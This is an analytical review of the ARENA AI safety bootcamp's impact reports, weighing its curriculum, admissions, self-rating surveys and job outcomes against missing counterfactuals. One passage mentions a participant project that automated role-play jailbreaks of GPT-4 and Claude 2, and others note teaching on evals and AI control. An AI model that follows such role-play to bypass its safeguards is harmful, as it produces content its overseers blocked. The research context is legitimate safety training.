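# The ARENA impact reports: what an AI alignment engineering bootcamp has shown about its results

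## What ARENA is and how its reports measure success

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a London bootcamp that teaches machine learning engineering to people who want to work on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Each run lasts four or five weeks and takes about 30 people. Attendance is free, and ARENA covers travel, housing and meals but offers no stipend. The bootcamp is held at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a Shoreditch office shared by safety organisations such as Apollo Research, independent researchers and several other training programmes. After most runs, the staff publish an impact report on LessWrong or the EA Forum, discussion sites that many AI safety researchers read. These reports supply most of the public evidence on whether the bootcamp is effective.

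Callum McDougall founded ARENA and has since done interpretability research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *ARENA 2.0*, their report on the 2023 run, O'Rourke and McDougall argued that a lack of hands-on engineering experience was keeping people out of careers in the field. Universities lagged behind current practice (participants said their undergraduate courses had not taught them how modern language models are built), and studying alone was hard. The two based the course on a deep learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton, an earlier bootcamp by the safety organisation Redwood Research, and feedback from ARENA's first run.

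A new team took over for ARENA 4.0 in 2024, with Chloe Li as programme lead and James Fox as director. Since ARENA 5.0, James Hindmarch has led the programme, Joly Scriven has run its operations and David Quarel has headed the teaching assistants. McDougall still teaches on the programme and writes course material.

### Five weeks at LISA

The optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. Participants learn how to build one in PyTorch, a standard programming library, and how backpropagation works out which way to adjust each of the network's parameters. Those who already know this may arrive a week later, but only two of the 27 who started ARENA 8.0 did so, according to its report.

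Everyone then builds and trains a transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models. The same week, they are introduced to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its outputs. Participants reproduce published interpretability results. In one exercise, they trace which parts of a small language model identify who received something in a sentence about two people.

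The following week covers reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding some of its actions. Participants program standard algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then apply them to a language model, using human preferences as the source of reward. The next topic is evals, which are tests of what a language model can do or tends to do, especially where that could be dangerous. Participants begin with a threat model, a concrete account of how an AI system might cause harm. They write multiple-choice tests with a language model's help, then build and test agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps.

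In the final week, participants do a capstone project, a short piece of research on a subject they choose. One project from 2023 looked inside a maze-solving network to find out why it pursued the wrong goal. Another automated a way of getting GPT-4 and Claude 2 to produce harmful answers by having them play a character. Since ARENA 5.0, the week has also included careers talks and conversations with former participants.

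The syllabus has changed with the field. In 2023 it included four days on training at scale and nothing on evals. ARENA 4.0 added evals, and ARENA 8.0 added material on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to misbehave.

A typical day starts with a lecture. Participants then work through coding exercises in pairs and can message a teaching assistant on Slack when they get stuck. Before leaving, they fill in a two-minute feedback form, and an algorithm uses their feedback on that day's partner to choose later pairings. Guest researchers also give talks, at least two a week during ARENA 8.0.

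### Six reports and four criteria

The reports cover ARENA 2.0, which ran in May and June 2023, and every run from 4.0 to 8.0. ARENA 1.0 and 3.0 seem to have no reports. McDougall wrote in a comment under the 2.0 report that the first run had five full-time participants, all of whom went on to work that McDougall was excited about. The third run had 11 participants. *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)* (McDougall and O'Rourke, 2023), the announcement for applicants, gave its dates as 8 January to 2 February 2024.

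Li and Hindmarch wrote the ARENA 4.0 report, which Fox edited. Scriven and Hindmarch produced the ARENA 5.0 report, and Scriven has produced the later ones, with Hindmarch reviewing them. People with posts in the programme therefore wrote every report, and they did so soon after each run. The ARENA 6.0 report came out before the seventh run began in January 2026, and the ARENA 7.0 report came out before the eighth began in May. The latest report covers ARENA 8.0, which ended on 26 June 2026. ARENA scheduled a ninth run for October and November.

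O'Rourke and McDougall judged the 2023 run against three goals. They wanted participants to learn the machine learning that alignment research requires (alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend), to make progress towards careers in it, and to form their own views about the competing research agendas. By ARENA 4.0 the staff had settled on four criteria, which they have kept ever since:

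1. Source high-quality participants.
2. Upskill them in machine learning for AI safety work.
3. Integrate them with the existing AI safety community.
4. Accelerate their move into AI safety careers.

The goals for skills and careers carried over almost unchanged. Integration, previously a means to a career because participants met people who could help them find work, became a goal in its own right. The goal about participants' own views was dropped. Li, Hindmarch and Fox do not say why, but it had always been awkward to assess because, as O'Rourke and McDougall remarked, there was no correct belief to measure anyone against. It was also the only goal concerning judgement about which research is worth doing, and none of the later criteria replaces it.

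Unlike the other criteria, sourcing concerns the people ARENA starts with, so a run of the program could fully meet it before the first lecture.

Two plans from 2023 would have made the evidence much stronger, but the later reports contain no results from either. O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact participants after about six months to ask whether ARENA had helped them get their current position and whether they used what they had learned. They also wanted a way to mark each capstone on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and engineering practice, so they would not have to rely on participants' self-reports.

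### What the surveys can and cannot compare

Nearly all the evidence comes from surveys of participants. In 2023 the main one was an exit survey, in which O'Rourke and McDougall asked how far ARENA had met the career needs that people had most often mentioned in their applications. Since ARENA 4.0, staff have surveyed each cohort at the start and on the last day. Participants give numerical ratings and answer multiple-choice and open questions. To analyse the open answers, staff highlight key words, group them into recurring themes, review the themes and count how many people raised each one. A participant counts at most once towards each theme but can count towards several themes.

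That last rule makes the percentages easy to misread. The 5.0 report divides each count by the number of people who answered, while the reports from 6.0 onwards divide it by the total number of mentions. The newer method gives lower percentages for the same answers, so comparing a theme's share in the 5.0 report with its share in a later one requires the raw counts.

The ARENA 4.0 staff surveyed participants at the start and end of the program but published only one comparison between the two surveys, on the question "How confident are you that AI safety is the right field for you?" They asked about skills only on the last day, when participants rated their confidence in particular technical tasks out of seven. A high score may come from someone who learned a great deal or from someone who could already do the task when they arrived.

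Scriven and Hindmarch fixed this for ARENA 5.0 by making the opening and closing surveys cover the same subjects. In both surveys, participants rated themselves in each subject from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). After ARENA 6.0, however, some participants pointed out that they had not known enough at the start to see how little they knew. For ARENA 7.0 and 8.0, the staff therefore added a closing question about how accurate the opening self-rating had been.

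A matched pair of self-ratings shows change, but change has several possible causes. For any one participant,

*change in rating = effect of ARENA + change that would have happened anyway + change in how the participant uses the scale.*

The surveys measure only the left-hand side. The middle term on the right is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person over the same weeks without the programme. Researchers usually estimate this by following similar people who did not attend, but ARENA's reports have no such group. O'Rourke and McDougall acknowledged the difficulty in 2023, noting that people could learn the same skills from other programmes or online. A reader of the 4.0 report also asked what the counterfactual was for the participants who had found jobs.

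For skills, the missing comparison group is probably a modest problem, and the use of the scale a larger one, because few people with a full-time job would happen to learn to program a PPO agent in five weeks. The missing comparison group is a bigger problem for careers. Someone who spends five weeks at an AI safety bootcamp was very likely already trying to enter the field, and some participants have a job offer when they arrive, including all six who had confirmed jobs at the end of ARENA 8.0.

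Admissions add a selection effect, a difference in outcomes caused by who got in rather than by what the programme did for them. ARENA's staff choose people based on how likely they are to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development, and on their technical aptitude, especially in programming. Both are also among the best predictors of a later job in technical AI safety. If the staff choose well, alumni should do better than rejected applicants even if the alumni learned nothing in the five weeks. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a forum post, goes further and argues that ARENA "primarily functions as a signaling mechanism", which would mean that a place on it helps people mainly by showing others that they are capable.

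### Who applies and who gets in

Participants' motivation matters because the engineering that ARENA teaches is just as useful for making AI systems more powerful. The first response to the 2.0 report was that ARENA seemed to have trained a cohort of potential capabilities researchers, the people who do that work. McDougall replied that the staff had selected strongly for familiarity with alignment and had advertised where people with that background would see it. They still advertise narrowly, through the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, AI safety channels and their own mailing list.

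Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and then have an online interview. The test is modelled on Leetcode, a website of short programming puzzles that many software companies use in hiring. For ARENA 4.0, the staff fitted the whole process into about a month, and they believed the rush lost them strong candidates. Since ARENA 6.0, successful applicants have had roughly six weeks' notice. The staff keep some details of how they choose private to avoid problems in later rounds. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't tell how much each stage counts.

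| Run | Dates | Applications | Selected | Participants | Doctorate held or in progress | Over a year as a software engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Sept–Oct 2024 | about 350 | 33 | 33 | 4 | 10 (over four years) |
| 5.0 | Apr–May 2025 | about 350 (about 330 in the 7.0 report) | 33 | 28 | 11 | 5 |
| 6.0 | Sept–Oct 2025 | about 280 | 31 | 27 | 7 | 6 |
| 7.0 | Jan–Feb 2026 | about 370 | 34, plus 4 from earlier rounds | 29 | 7 | 7 |
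| 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 571 | 35 (30 offers in the summary) | 26 finishers | 12 | 4 |

Scriven's summary and the main text give different numbers for how many applicants ARENA 8.0 accepted. The summary lists 30 offers and 27 people who started the course, one of whom left partway through. The main text lists 35 people selected, eight of whom could not come, which leaves the 27 who started. Depending on which number is used, staff accepted about one applicant in 16 to 19, compared with roughly one in 11 for ARENA 4.0.

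The balance between engineers and academics has shifted back and forth across cohorts. ARENA 4.0 had ten engineers with more than four years' experience and only four people who had or were pursuing a doctorate. In the next run, doctoral researchers outnumbered experienced engineers by two to one. The staff had not planned this shift and thought it might have resulted from the value they placed on engagement with AI safety. ARENA 6.0 brought in more undergraduates, and ARENA 7.0 a large group of mid-career engineers. ARENA 8.0 leaned most towards academia, with researchers from fields as distant as epidemiology and particle physics. Eight of the 26 people who finished it had come from AI safety work or fellowships.

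In each report, the staff describe the cohort as strong, whatever its composition. They counted ten experienced engineers as evidence of quality in one run and twelve doctoral researchers in another. They may well be right each time, since people can become good at this work by different routes. But if such different backgrounds all count as evidence of quality, credentials do little to test the selection process.

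Participants' opening self-ratings have the same problem. When they were unusually high in RL and evals for ARENA 7.0, Scriven took them as a sign of a "particularly high-powered" cohort. Scriven thought the lower ratings for ARENA 8.0 probably reflected doctoral researchers from other fields who were well aware of what they did not know. Both readings are plausible, but the ratings are a weak check if they support the same conclusion whether they rise or fall. The 6.0 report also mistakenly gives the ARENA 5.0 average opening scores, 3.4 for interpretability and 3.9 for evals, in its section on selection. Elsewhere it gives 3.7 and 4.2 for the 6.0 cohort.

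Low admission rates are even weaker evidence. They reflect demand for places, and they vary with the size of the mailing list and the length of the application window. They would be just as low if staff had selected participants at random.

Testing whether selection works would mean checking whether people with high marks in the coding test and interview went on to do more in AI safety than those who only just got in or narrowly missed. None of the reports includes coding test scores or data on what rejected applicants did later. ARENA's staff say they have looked at applicants near the borderline and found that attending made a difference, but they have not published the analysis, and they accept that the value of having ARENA on one's CV could explain the result.

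ARENA already has records of another comparison group, the 26 people who won a place in the four runs from 5.0 to 8.0 but did not take it up. The comparison would be imperfect because the group is small, at least three people only deferred to a later run, and the rest had reasons, such as visas or personal circumstances, that may themselves affect a career. But they passed the same test and interview as the participants, so a short email asking what they are doing now would provide more evidence about ARENA's effect than another round of ratings on the last day.

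## What participants said they learned and gained

By the end of ARENA 4.0, most participants felt able to do what the course had taught them. According to the ARENA 4.0 report, their average confidence in a few technical tasks from each subject was 6.0 out of seven for evals, 5.64 for mechanistic interpretability and 5.44 for RL. There are no ratings from the start of the course to compare these with, so they don't show how much participants improved. The scores also don't reliably indicate how good the teaching was. Evals scored highest even though ARENA was teaching it for the first time, and the 12 participants who filled in a separate form about that week rated their enjoyment only 4.9 out of seven. Their most common complaint was bugs in the code.

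### Ratings before and after the course

The table shows participants' average self-ratings out of ten before and after each run since ARENA 5.0, first for each subject and then for three of the specific tasks the surveys covered. A circuit is a group of parts inside a network that together do a particular job, and a DQN agent learns to predict how much reward each action will bring.

| | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
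|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 6.8 → 8.4 | 6.8 → 8.0 | 6.2 → 8.7 | 5.7 → 8.0 |
| PyTorch | 5.0 → 7.4 | 5.1 → 7.1 | 4.9 → 7.4 | 4.3 → 7.0 |
| Interpretability | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.3 |
| RL | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Evals | 3.9 → 7.5 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| *Task:* identifying circuits | 4.0 → 8.0 | 4.2 → 7.9 | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
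| *Task:* building a DQN agent | 4.0 → 8.2 | 4.2 → 7.6 | 6.1 → 9.3 | 3.3 → 7.9 |
| *Task:* designing evals | 4.2 → 9.0 | 5.2 → 8.7 | 6.4 → 9.3 | 5.0 → 8.1 |

The average rating in interpretability, RL and evals rose by 2.4 to 3.6 points in all four cohorts. The cohorts had quite different backgrounds, so the rise is unlikely to be a fluke of one intake. Smaller differences between cohorts mean little. The reports give no measure of how widely individual ratings varied, but if the standard deviation were two points, the average for 26 people would have a standard error of about 0.4.

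Two errors in the reports slightly affect the table. The ARENA 8.0 report gives the closing score for interpretability as 6.4 in its summary but 6.3 in its main text. The ARENA 6.0 report includes a second set of opening scores, which belongs to the previous cohort. This error matters more, because using those scores would give a gain of 2.7 in interpretability instead of 2.4, and 3.1 in evals instead of 2.8.

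Ratings of specific tasks usually rise more than ratings of a whole subject. In ARENA 5.0, confidence in designing evals went from 4.2 to 9.0, while the rating for evals overall went from 3.9 to 7.5. The pattern seems to break in the two latest runs, where designing evals rose by less than evals overall, but those participants started higher and had less room to improve. Schiekirka, Anders and Raupach (2014), in *Assessment of two different types of bias affecting the results*, a study of medical students, used a measure that allows for this. Adapted to ARENA's scale, it is

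*performance gain = (closing rating − opening rating) ÷ (10 − opening rating),*

or the share of the possible improvement that participants reported making. For designing evals, it comes to 83% in ARENA 5.0 and 81% in ARENA 7.0, against 59% and 62% for evals overall. On this measure, every task in the four reports beats the subject it belongs to.

One reason is that participants had just spent hours on these tasks. The other is that a task, unlike a subject, has a clear end point. Someone who has built a working DQN agent can reasonably rate themselves ten out of ten at building one. But the more they learn about RL, the more of it they find they haven't studied, so they feel further from being a "complete expert", the top of the scale. *Five ways to get a grip on grouped self-assessments of competence* (Zhao and D'Eon, 2020) recommends asking about specific, observable skills because people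 interpret broad topics differently.

The task ratings are therefore the better evidence that participants learned what ARENA taught, but they are weak evidence that participants can do research. In the reports on ARENA 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0, staff wrote that the interpretability week had turned beginners into "competent practitioners" who could contribute to research in the field, but an average self-rating of six or seven can't support that claim.

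### How long self-study would have taken

Participants also guess how many weeks they would have needed to learn each week's content alone, to the same standard.

| Week | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| RL | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Evals | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
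| **Reported total** | 10.2 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

ARENA 8.0 participants estimated that self-study would have taken 2.6 + 2.4 + 3.3 + 1.3 = 9.6 weeks, about 2.4 times as long as the four weeks of taught content. The ARENA 4.0 estimates add up to 10.8 weeks, but the reported total is 10.2. Counting the fundamentals week as zero for the eight of 33 participants who did not take it gives the reported figure.

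The ARENA 4.0 staff told participants to assume they would have ARENA's materials, which are free online, but no lectures, teaching assistants or programming partner. Later reports refer to self-studying "the content", which suggests the same assumption. The estimate therefore covers the value of attending in person, but not the value of the curriculum to people who would otherwise have had to find or create one. When O'Rourke and McDougall asked the 2023 cohort about learning without ARENA at all, most gave eight out of ten to the statement that they could not have learned the interpretability material.

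Taken at face value, participants' estimates imply that ARENA 8.0 saved each person about five and a half weeks. That may be too low, because the question assumes that people studying alone would finish. One participant wrote that the main benefit was not speed but "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", and an ARENA 5.0 participant had been losing momentum after a single week of working through the material at home. The estimate may also be too high, because participants were guessing about something they hadn't done, just after a course they enjoyed.

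Participants' estimates may also depend on how much of the material they covered. The interpretability estimate fell to 2.4 weeks in ARENA 8.0. ARENA had added material to that week, and some participants reported that they and others got only about halfway through it. If people estimated the time for only the part they had finished, the figure could have fallen because the week had too much material rather than because the subject was easier.

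Evals has the lowest estimate in every run except ARENA 7.0, where it ties with fundamentals. An estimate of 1.3 weeks means that being at LISA saves about a day and a half. Yet in all four runs from 5.0 onwards, self-rated skill rose more in evals than in any other subject. The two results are compatible because participants learned a lot about evals, and most of it was not very hard to learn.

ARENA's staff have treated the low estimates as a reason to improve the evals week. After ARENA 4.0 they wanted more challenging material, and the ARENA 5.0 report listed evals as a section to improve because participants felt they could get through it by themselves. Staff then rebuilt the exercises on agents around Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evals, and later added AI control, but the estimate has barely changed. In the ARENA 8.0 report, Scriven accepted that participants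 could have learned much of the week's material independently.

### How well the ratings track skill

Suppose someone rates their RL skill at four before the course because they have read about the subject. Five weeks later, they understand what it involves and realise they started at two. If they now rate themselves at six, the surveys record a gain of two points, although by their new standard they have gained four. Psychologists call it response shift when learning changes the scale on which people judge themselves.

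Some ARENA 6.0 participants described this, and a footnote in the report on that run attributes it to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their ability. The two ideas overlap, but the Dunning–Kruger effect is an error in judging oneself at a given time, while response shift is a change over time in the standard used. Response shift can therefore happen even to people who judged themselves sensibly by their original standard.

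If response shift were strong at ARENA, most participants should say in hindsight that their opening ratings were too high. When staff asked the ARENA 7.0 cohort, roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and accurately. In ARENA 8.0, most thought their ratings had been broadly accurate, a sizeable minority thought they had rated themselves too low, and only two thought they had rated themselves too high. An opening rating that is too low makes the gain look larger than it was. So the answers give little reason to think that the ratings understate what participants learned, and those from ARENA 8.0 hint that the ratings overstate it. The answers can't be used to correct the scores, because staff didn't ask participants for a new rating in each subject.

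Zhao and D'Eon recommend asking participants after a course to rate their present ability first and then their ability at the start, using the same standard for both. Schiekirka and colleagues explain that this method also has a weakness, because people expect a course to have taught them something, and those who put a lot of effort into it may want to justify that effort. They cite an earlier trial in which students looked back and reported considerable improvement from a course that had been ineffective.

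In one study, 83 medical students rated themselves on 33 learning objectives before and after a six-week module on the heart and lungs, then re-rated their starting level. The average performance gain was 58.9% with the original opening ratings and 62.2% with the revised ones. If ARENA's participants are similar, the choice between original and revised opening ratings would make little difference. Wishful thinking could still affect the closing rating under either method, because people who have given up five weeks for a bootcamp have a strong motive to believe it worked.

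A larger problem is that self-ratings match tested ability only loosely. Zell and Krizan combined reviews covering many kinds of ability and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their ability and their performance, according to *People have modest, not good, insight into their face recognition ability*. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Results for programming vary. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), 60 people took a 16-question Python test and estimated how many answers they had got right. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.35 with their scores. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015), a review, includes one study in which programmers' ratings of their own experience from 1 to 10 had a correlation of 0.54 with performance. Another study in the review, with a small sample, found no correlation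 between self-assessed expertise and performance.

These correlations concern differences between individuals, whereas ARENA publishes cohort averages. Zhao and D'Eon argue that such averages can be accurate even when individual ratings are not. That is plausible when some people rate themselves too high and others too low, because their errors partly cancel, but errors that most of the cohort shares would still distort the average. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI did better on tests than those without it but did not rate their own knowledge any higher, so comparing the groups' self-ratings would have missed the difference in learning.

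Self-ratings are better for measuring confidence than skill. Word (2017) argued this in *When Do Workshops Work?*, a reply to a study by Feldon and colleagues. They had graded the written work of 294 doctoral students and found no benefit from short courses taken at the start of the degree. Word accepted their criticism of self-assessment as a measure of performance, but defended it for confidence, motivation and work habits. Word also pointed out that only 48 of the students had attended a short course, and that the courses had different aims. ARENA wants its participants to leave more confident, and the surveys are good evidence that they do, but only indirect evidence of skill.

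The most direct evidence of skill comes from the capstone projects. ARENA has not published marks for them or any other test of skill at the end of the course, but outsiders can read finished projects. One from 2023 traced how language models store and gather information across long prompts, and another searched GPT-2 XL, an older language model, for internal signals of whether a statement is true. Unlike a rating of nine out of ten, these projects show that some participants could carry out a piece of research by the end of the course.

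The selection of projects can't show what a typical participant gained, because O'Rourke and McDougall picked the ones that had impressed them most, experienced researchers had mentored several of the teams, and some participants kept working on their projects long after the course. The ARENA 4.0 report links to two capstones, and the later reports present none. Readers would learn much more if outsiders marked every project, or if participants did a short practical task on the first and last days, such as building a small agent without help. ARENA already tests applicants' programming, so the task would not be a big addition.

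### Community, enjoyment and criticism

ARENA judges its third criterion, integration into the AI safety community, mainly by how valuable participants found being at LISA, which they score out of ten. They also score other parts of their experience.

| | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of being at LISA | 8.9 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Overall enjoyment | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.9 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
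| Teaching quality | 8.3 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Enjoyment of exercises | 8.5 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 8.1 |

Participants clearly like being at LISA. In ARENA 7.0, 26 of the 29 rated it ten out of ten and the other three gave it nine. In ARENA 8.0, 21 of 26 gave it ten and the other five averaged about seven. When scores are this close to the maximum, a few unhappy people can noticeably lower the average. Four participants in ARENA 8.0 said the office had become crowded enough to affect their concentration, and some mentioned talks held right beside the main working area.

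The reports make two errors about earlier scores. Scriven called ARENA 6.0's teaching score of 8.7 the highest on record, but noted a few lines later that the previous run scored 9.3. The ARENA 7.0 report gives the previous run's enjoyment score as 8.7 instead of 8.9, which slightly overstates the improvement to 9.7.

In the 2023 survey, 13 of 16 respondents strongly agreed that they now had more valuable connections in the field. This is more direct evidence of joining the community than valuing the office is. Later reports have no equivalent score, but they quote participants on how they met people, often over lunch. One ARENA 4.0 participant met a team from another programme at LISA that was working on a very similar project. Counting how many of these contacts led to joint work six months later would show whether they lasted.

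Enjoyment is a poor measure of learning. It fell by almost a point between ARENA 7.0 and 8.0, while the self-rated gain stayed at 3.0 in RL, rose slightly in evals and fell in interpretability. ARENA 8.0 took place during a series of heatwaves, and participants commuted 40 minutes from rooms without air conditioning, which could easily have lowered their enjoyment without affecting how much they learned.

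When staff asked participants for the most valuable thing they had gained, the top answer in ARENA 4.0 was meeting talented, like-minded people. Machine learning skills and knowledge came first in ARENA 5.0, 7.0 and 8.0, while connections came first in 6.0. In ARENA 8.0, skills received 18 of 39 mentions, connections 12 and confidence five. Between 12 and 14 people in each cohort since ARENA 6.0 have mentioned connections, so the community has remained about as important to participants even when skills came first. Mentions of confidence have varied more, from 13 in ARENA 6.0 to five in 8.0.

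Some of the percentages staff drew from these answers are less impressive than they look. The ARENA 5.0 report states that 96% of responses named skills or relationships. That equals the 57% who mentioned skills plus the 39% who mentioned meeting people, but adding the two would double-count anyone who mentioned both. In the ARENA 8.0 report, 90% of mentions concerned skills, connections or confidence, the three things in ARENA's mission statement. The only other category was career prospects, so a high figure was almost inevitable.

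The criticisms are more useful because they point to specific things ARENA could change. About ten of the 26 participants in ARENA 8.0 criticised the morning lectures, most often for being rushed, especially in RL, while a similar number praised them. Some participants found the evals exercises less polished than the earlier ones and wanted quicker feedback on whether they were on the right track. They also wanted more guidance on what makes an eval good, including baselines and statistical significance. Most participants liked pair programming, but opinions differed more on it than on any other part of the course.

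Six people thought ARENA 8.0 was too short and nobody thought it was too long. They mostly wanted time to review the material and catch up when they fell behind. Eight people had found ARENA 6.0 too short, and some had suggested spending two weeks on interpretability. Moving a day or two from evals to interpretability would fit both these complaints and the self-study estimates. Several participants who criticised the evals week still said ARENA should keep it, so dropping it altogether would go too far.

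## Jobs, career plans and cost

ARENA's staff judge their fourth criterion, careers, mainly by asking each cohort about their job situation on the last day. The best outcome is a confirmed role, meaning a full-time AI safety position that an employer has already offered and that starts within four months.

### Career status on the last day

| | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
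| Participants | 33 | 28 | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Confirmed role | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| In a hiring process | not given | not given | at least 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Applying | 24, including those planning to | 13 | 15 | 14 | 8 |
| Planning to apply | counted above | 6 | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| None of these | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The groups in the ARENA 6.0 column overlap because one of the four people with a confirmed role was also applying or planning to apply. The ARENA 7.0 report gives no number for confirmed roles, but there were probably none, since the other groups add up to all 29 participants. Its main text gives 25 people as applying or planning to apply, while its summary gives 24, plus one who worked on alignment part-time and didn't want to go full-time.

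Across the five runs, 22 of 143 participants (about 15%) had a confirmed role, but not all of these were new jobs. The eight people with confirmed roles in ARENA 5.0 were mainly research scientists or doctoral students, and the reports on 5.0 and 6.0 both include offers to "continue pursuing" work in the field. Someone who took five weeks out of a doctorate in AI safety and then went back to it could therefore count as having a confirmed role.

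The number of confirmed roles also bears little relation to how well the course went. ARENA 7.0 had the happiest participants and no confirmed roles, while ARENA 8.0 had the lowest enjoyment score of the five runs and six confirmed roles. Participants' backgrounds are a likelier explanation, since the two runs with the most people already in the field also had the most confirmed roles. Eight participants in ARENA 5.0 were already alignment researchers and eight in ARENA 8.0 came from AI safety work or fellowships, compared with one alignment researcher in 6.0 and three AI safety researchers in 7.0. It isn't clear from the reports whether these were the people with offers.

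Applications and plans are far more common than jobs. Across the four most recent runs, 50 people were applying for AI safety roles on the last day, and another 30 were planning to. These numbers are hard to credit to ARENA because its staff choose applicants partly for how likely they are to pursue AI safety, and many may already have been applying when they arrived. The reports include no figure from the start of the program for comparison, but ARENA could get one by adding a question to its first survey. Plans are weaker evidence than applications, especially when people report them at the end of a week that includes careers talks.

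### How many jobs could be due to ARENA

All six offers in ARENA 8.0 predated the course. The same was true "for the most part" of the eight in ARENA 5.0, according to the ARENA report on that run, which means at least five of them. The number of roles that participants could have obtained during the course is therefore at most

*22 − 6 − 5 = 11,*

or about 8% of the 143. The true number may be much lower, because the reports on ARENA 4.0 and 6.0 don't say when their eight offers were made.

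A job offer that arrived during the course could still have come from an earlier application. A reader of the ARENA 4.0 report was impressed that four people had completed full hiring processes in about four weeks, and asked whether the employers shared the LISA office. Nobody replied on LessWrong. Introductions at LISA may have helped, but the simplest explanation is that some of the four had applied before the course began.

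Scriven and Hindmarch wrote in the 5.0 report that participants who already had job offers came largely because the course would help them do their new jobs better. That is a sensible reason to admit them, because someone about to start as a research engineer is certain to use the training, while someone hoping for such a job may never get one. But the benefit is then better work in jobs they had already secured, and ARENA has published nothing on how participants perform at work. A short survey of their managers a few months after the course would provide some initial evidence.

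The reports nevertheless present these roles as a result of the course. Every report since ARENA 5.0 includes nearly the same sentence, in which staff welcome the programme's impact in giving people the skills "to go directly into technical AI safety work". Eight people had confirmed roles in one of these reports, four in another and none in a third. In a fourth, six people had confirmed roles, but all six offers predated the course.

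Participants and staff have credited ARENA with one part-time job and at least five hiring processes over three runs. In ARENA 6.0, one person found a part-time AI safety role through the course, and staff reported that it had led to at least two hiring processes. One participant in ARENA 7.0 and two in ARENA 8.0 said the course had led to hiring processes for them.

Scriven called the two processes in ARENA 8.0 "counterfactual placements", but neither had yet led to a job. People usually know who introduced them to an employer, so the participants' accounts are fairly good evidence of how the processes began, but weaker evidence that they would have found nothing similar elsewhere.

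In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall called roles at the top safety labs rare and highly competitive, and Scriven described the job market similarly after ARENA 7.0. If several capable people apply for each position, an ARENA participant who gets one has probably displaced another applicant. The field then gains the difference between the two candidates, which may be small. It gains an extra researcher only if the post would otherwise have stayed empty, or if the participant starts work that nobody else would have done.

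### Hires after the last day

The last-day survey also leaves out anyone who found work later, which could make ARENA's effect look too small. Most people applying for jobs on the last day will not hear back for weeks. Liza Tennant, a participant in ARENA 5.0, was a researcher at Google DeepMind by the time of ARENA 6.0, four months later, and gave a talk to the new cohort. The reports don't say whether Tennant had that job lined up before ARENA. Other alumni who now work in AI safety also talk to later cohorts about careers, but the reports don't say how many.

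O'Rourke and McDougall hoped that people would go on from ARENA to programmes that train independent researchers, such as MATS, a longer fellowship in which participants do research with a mentor. Several people from the 2023 run joined a summer research fellowship in Cambridge. A fellowship may be a more realistic next step than a permanent job for someone new to the field, but none of the later reports gives the number of participants who went on to one.

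According to the 2023 report, one participant had already joined an OpenAI team that works on evals, and another had reached the final rounds of interviews for a research engineering job at DeepMind. Straight after the course, recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic asked the organisers whether any participants might suit them. This interest is useful evidence because the employers had no reason to flatter the bootcamp, but it doesn't show how much was due to the teaching and how much to the selection of participants.

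O'Rourke and McDougall expected the full results to take time because many participants were undergraduates who wouldn't be looking for work for another year or two. Neither ARENA nor its main funder seems to have published results from the planned six-month follow-up, or from any follow-up of a later run.

This is the most serious gap in the career evidence. The 117 people who took part in ARENA 4.0 to 7.0 have all had months or years to find work, and participants since 5.0 have received a certificate to display on LinkedIn, where many people list their jobs. One staff member could probably look most of them up in a few days. That would replace 22 early offers and about a hundred applications and plans with a record of what people did, though there would be no comparison group unless staff also looked up people who won a place but didn't attend.

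### Confidence that AI safety is the right field

Staff also ask participants, at the start and end of the course, to rate out of ten how confident they are that AI safety is the right field for them. Since ARENA 5.0, staff have also asked them on the last day to rate, out of ten, how much the course has strengthened their position to work in technical AI safety.

| | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
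|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the field | 7.7 → 8.2 | 7.9 → 8.4 | 7.7 → 8.4 | 8.3 → 8.7 | 7.4 → 8.7 |
| In a stronger position | not given | 8.9 | 8.7 | 9.1 | 8.6 |

Confidence rose in every run, by 0.4 to 0.7 points in the first four and by 1.3 in ARENA 8.0. The ARENA 8.0 cohort started lowest and so had more room to improve, but that explains only part of its larger rise, because it also gained half of the points it could have, compared with 22% to 30% in the earlier runs. ARENA 8.0 drew heavily on academics from other fields, who may have been less sure at first that they belonged. The cohort finished exactly as confident as the previous one.

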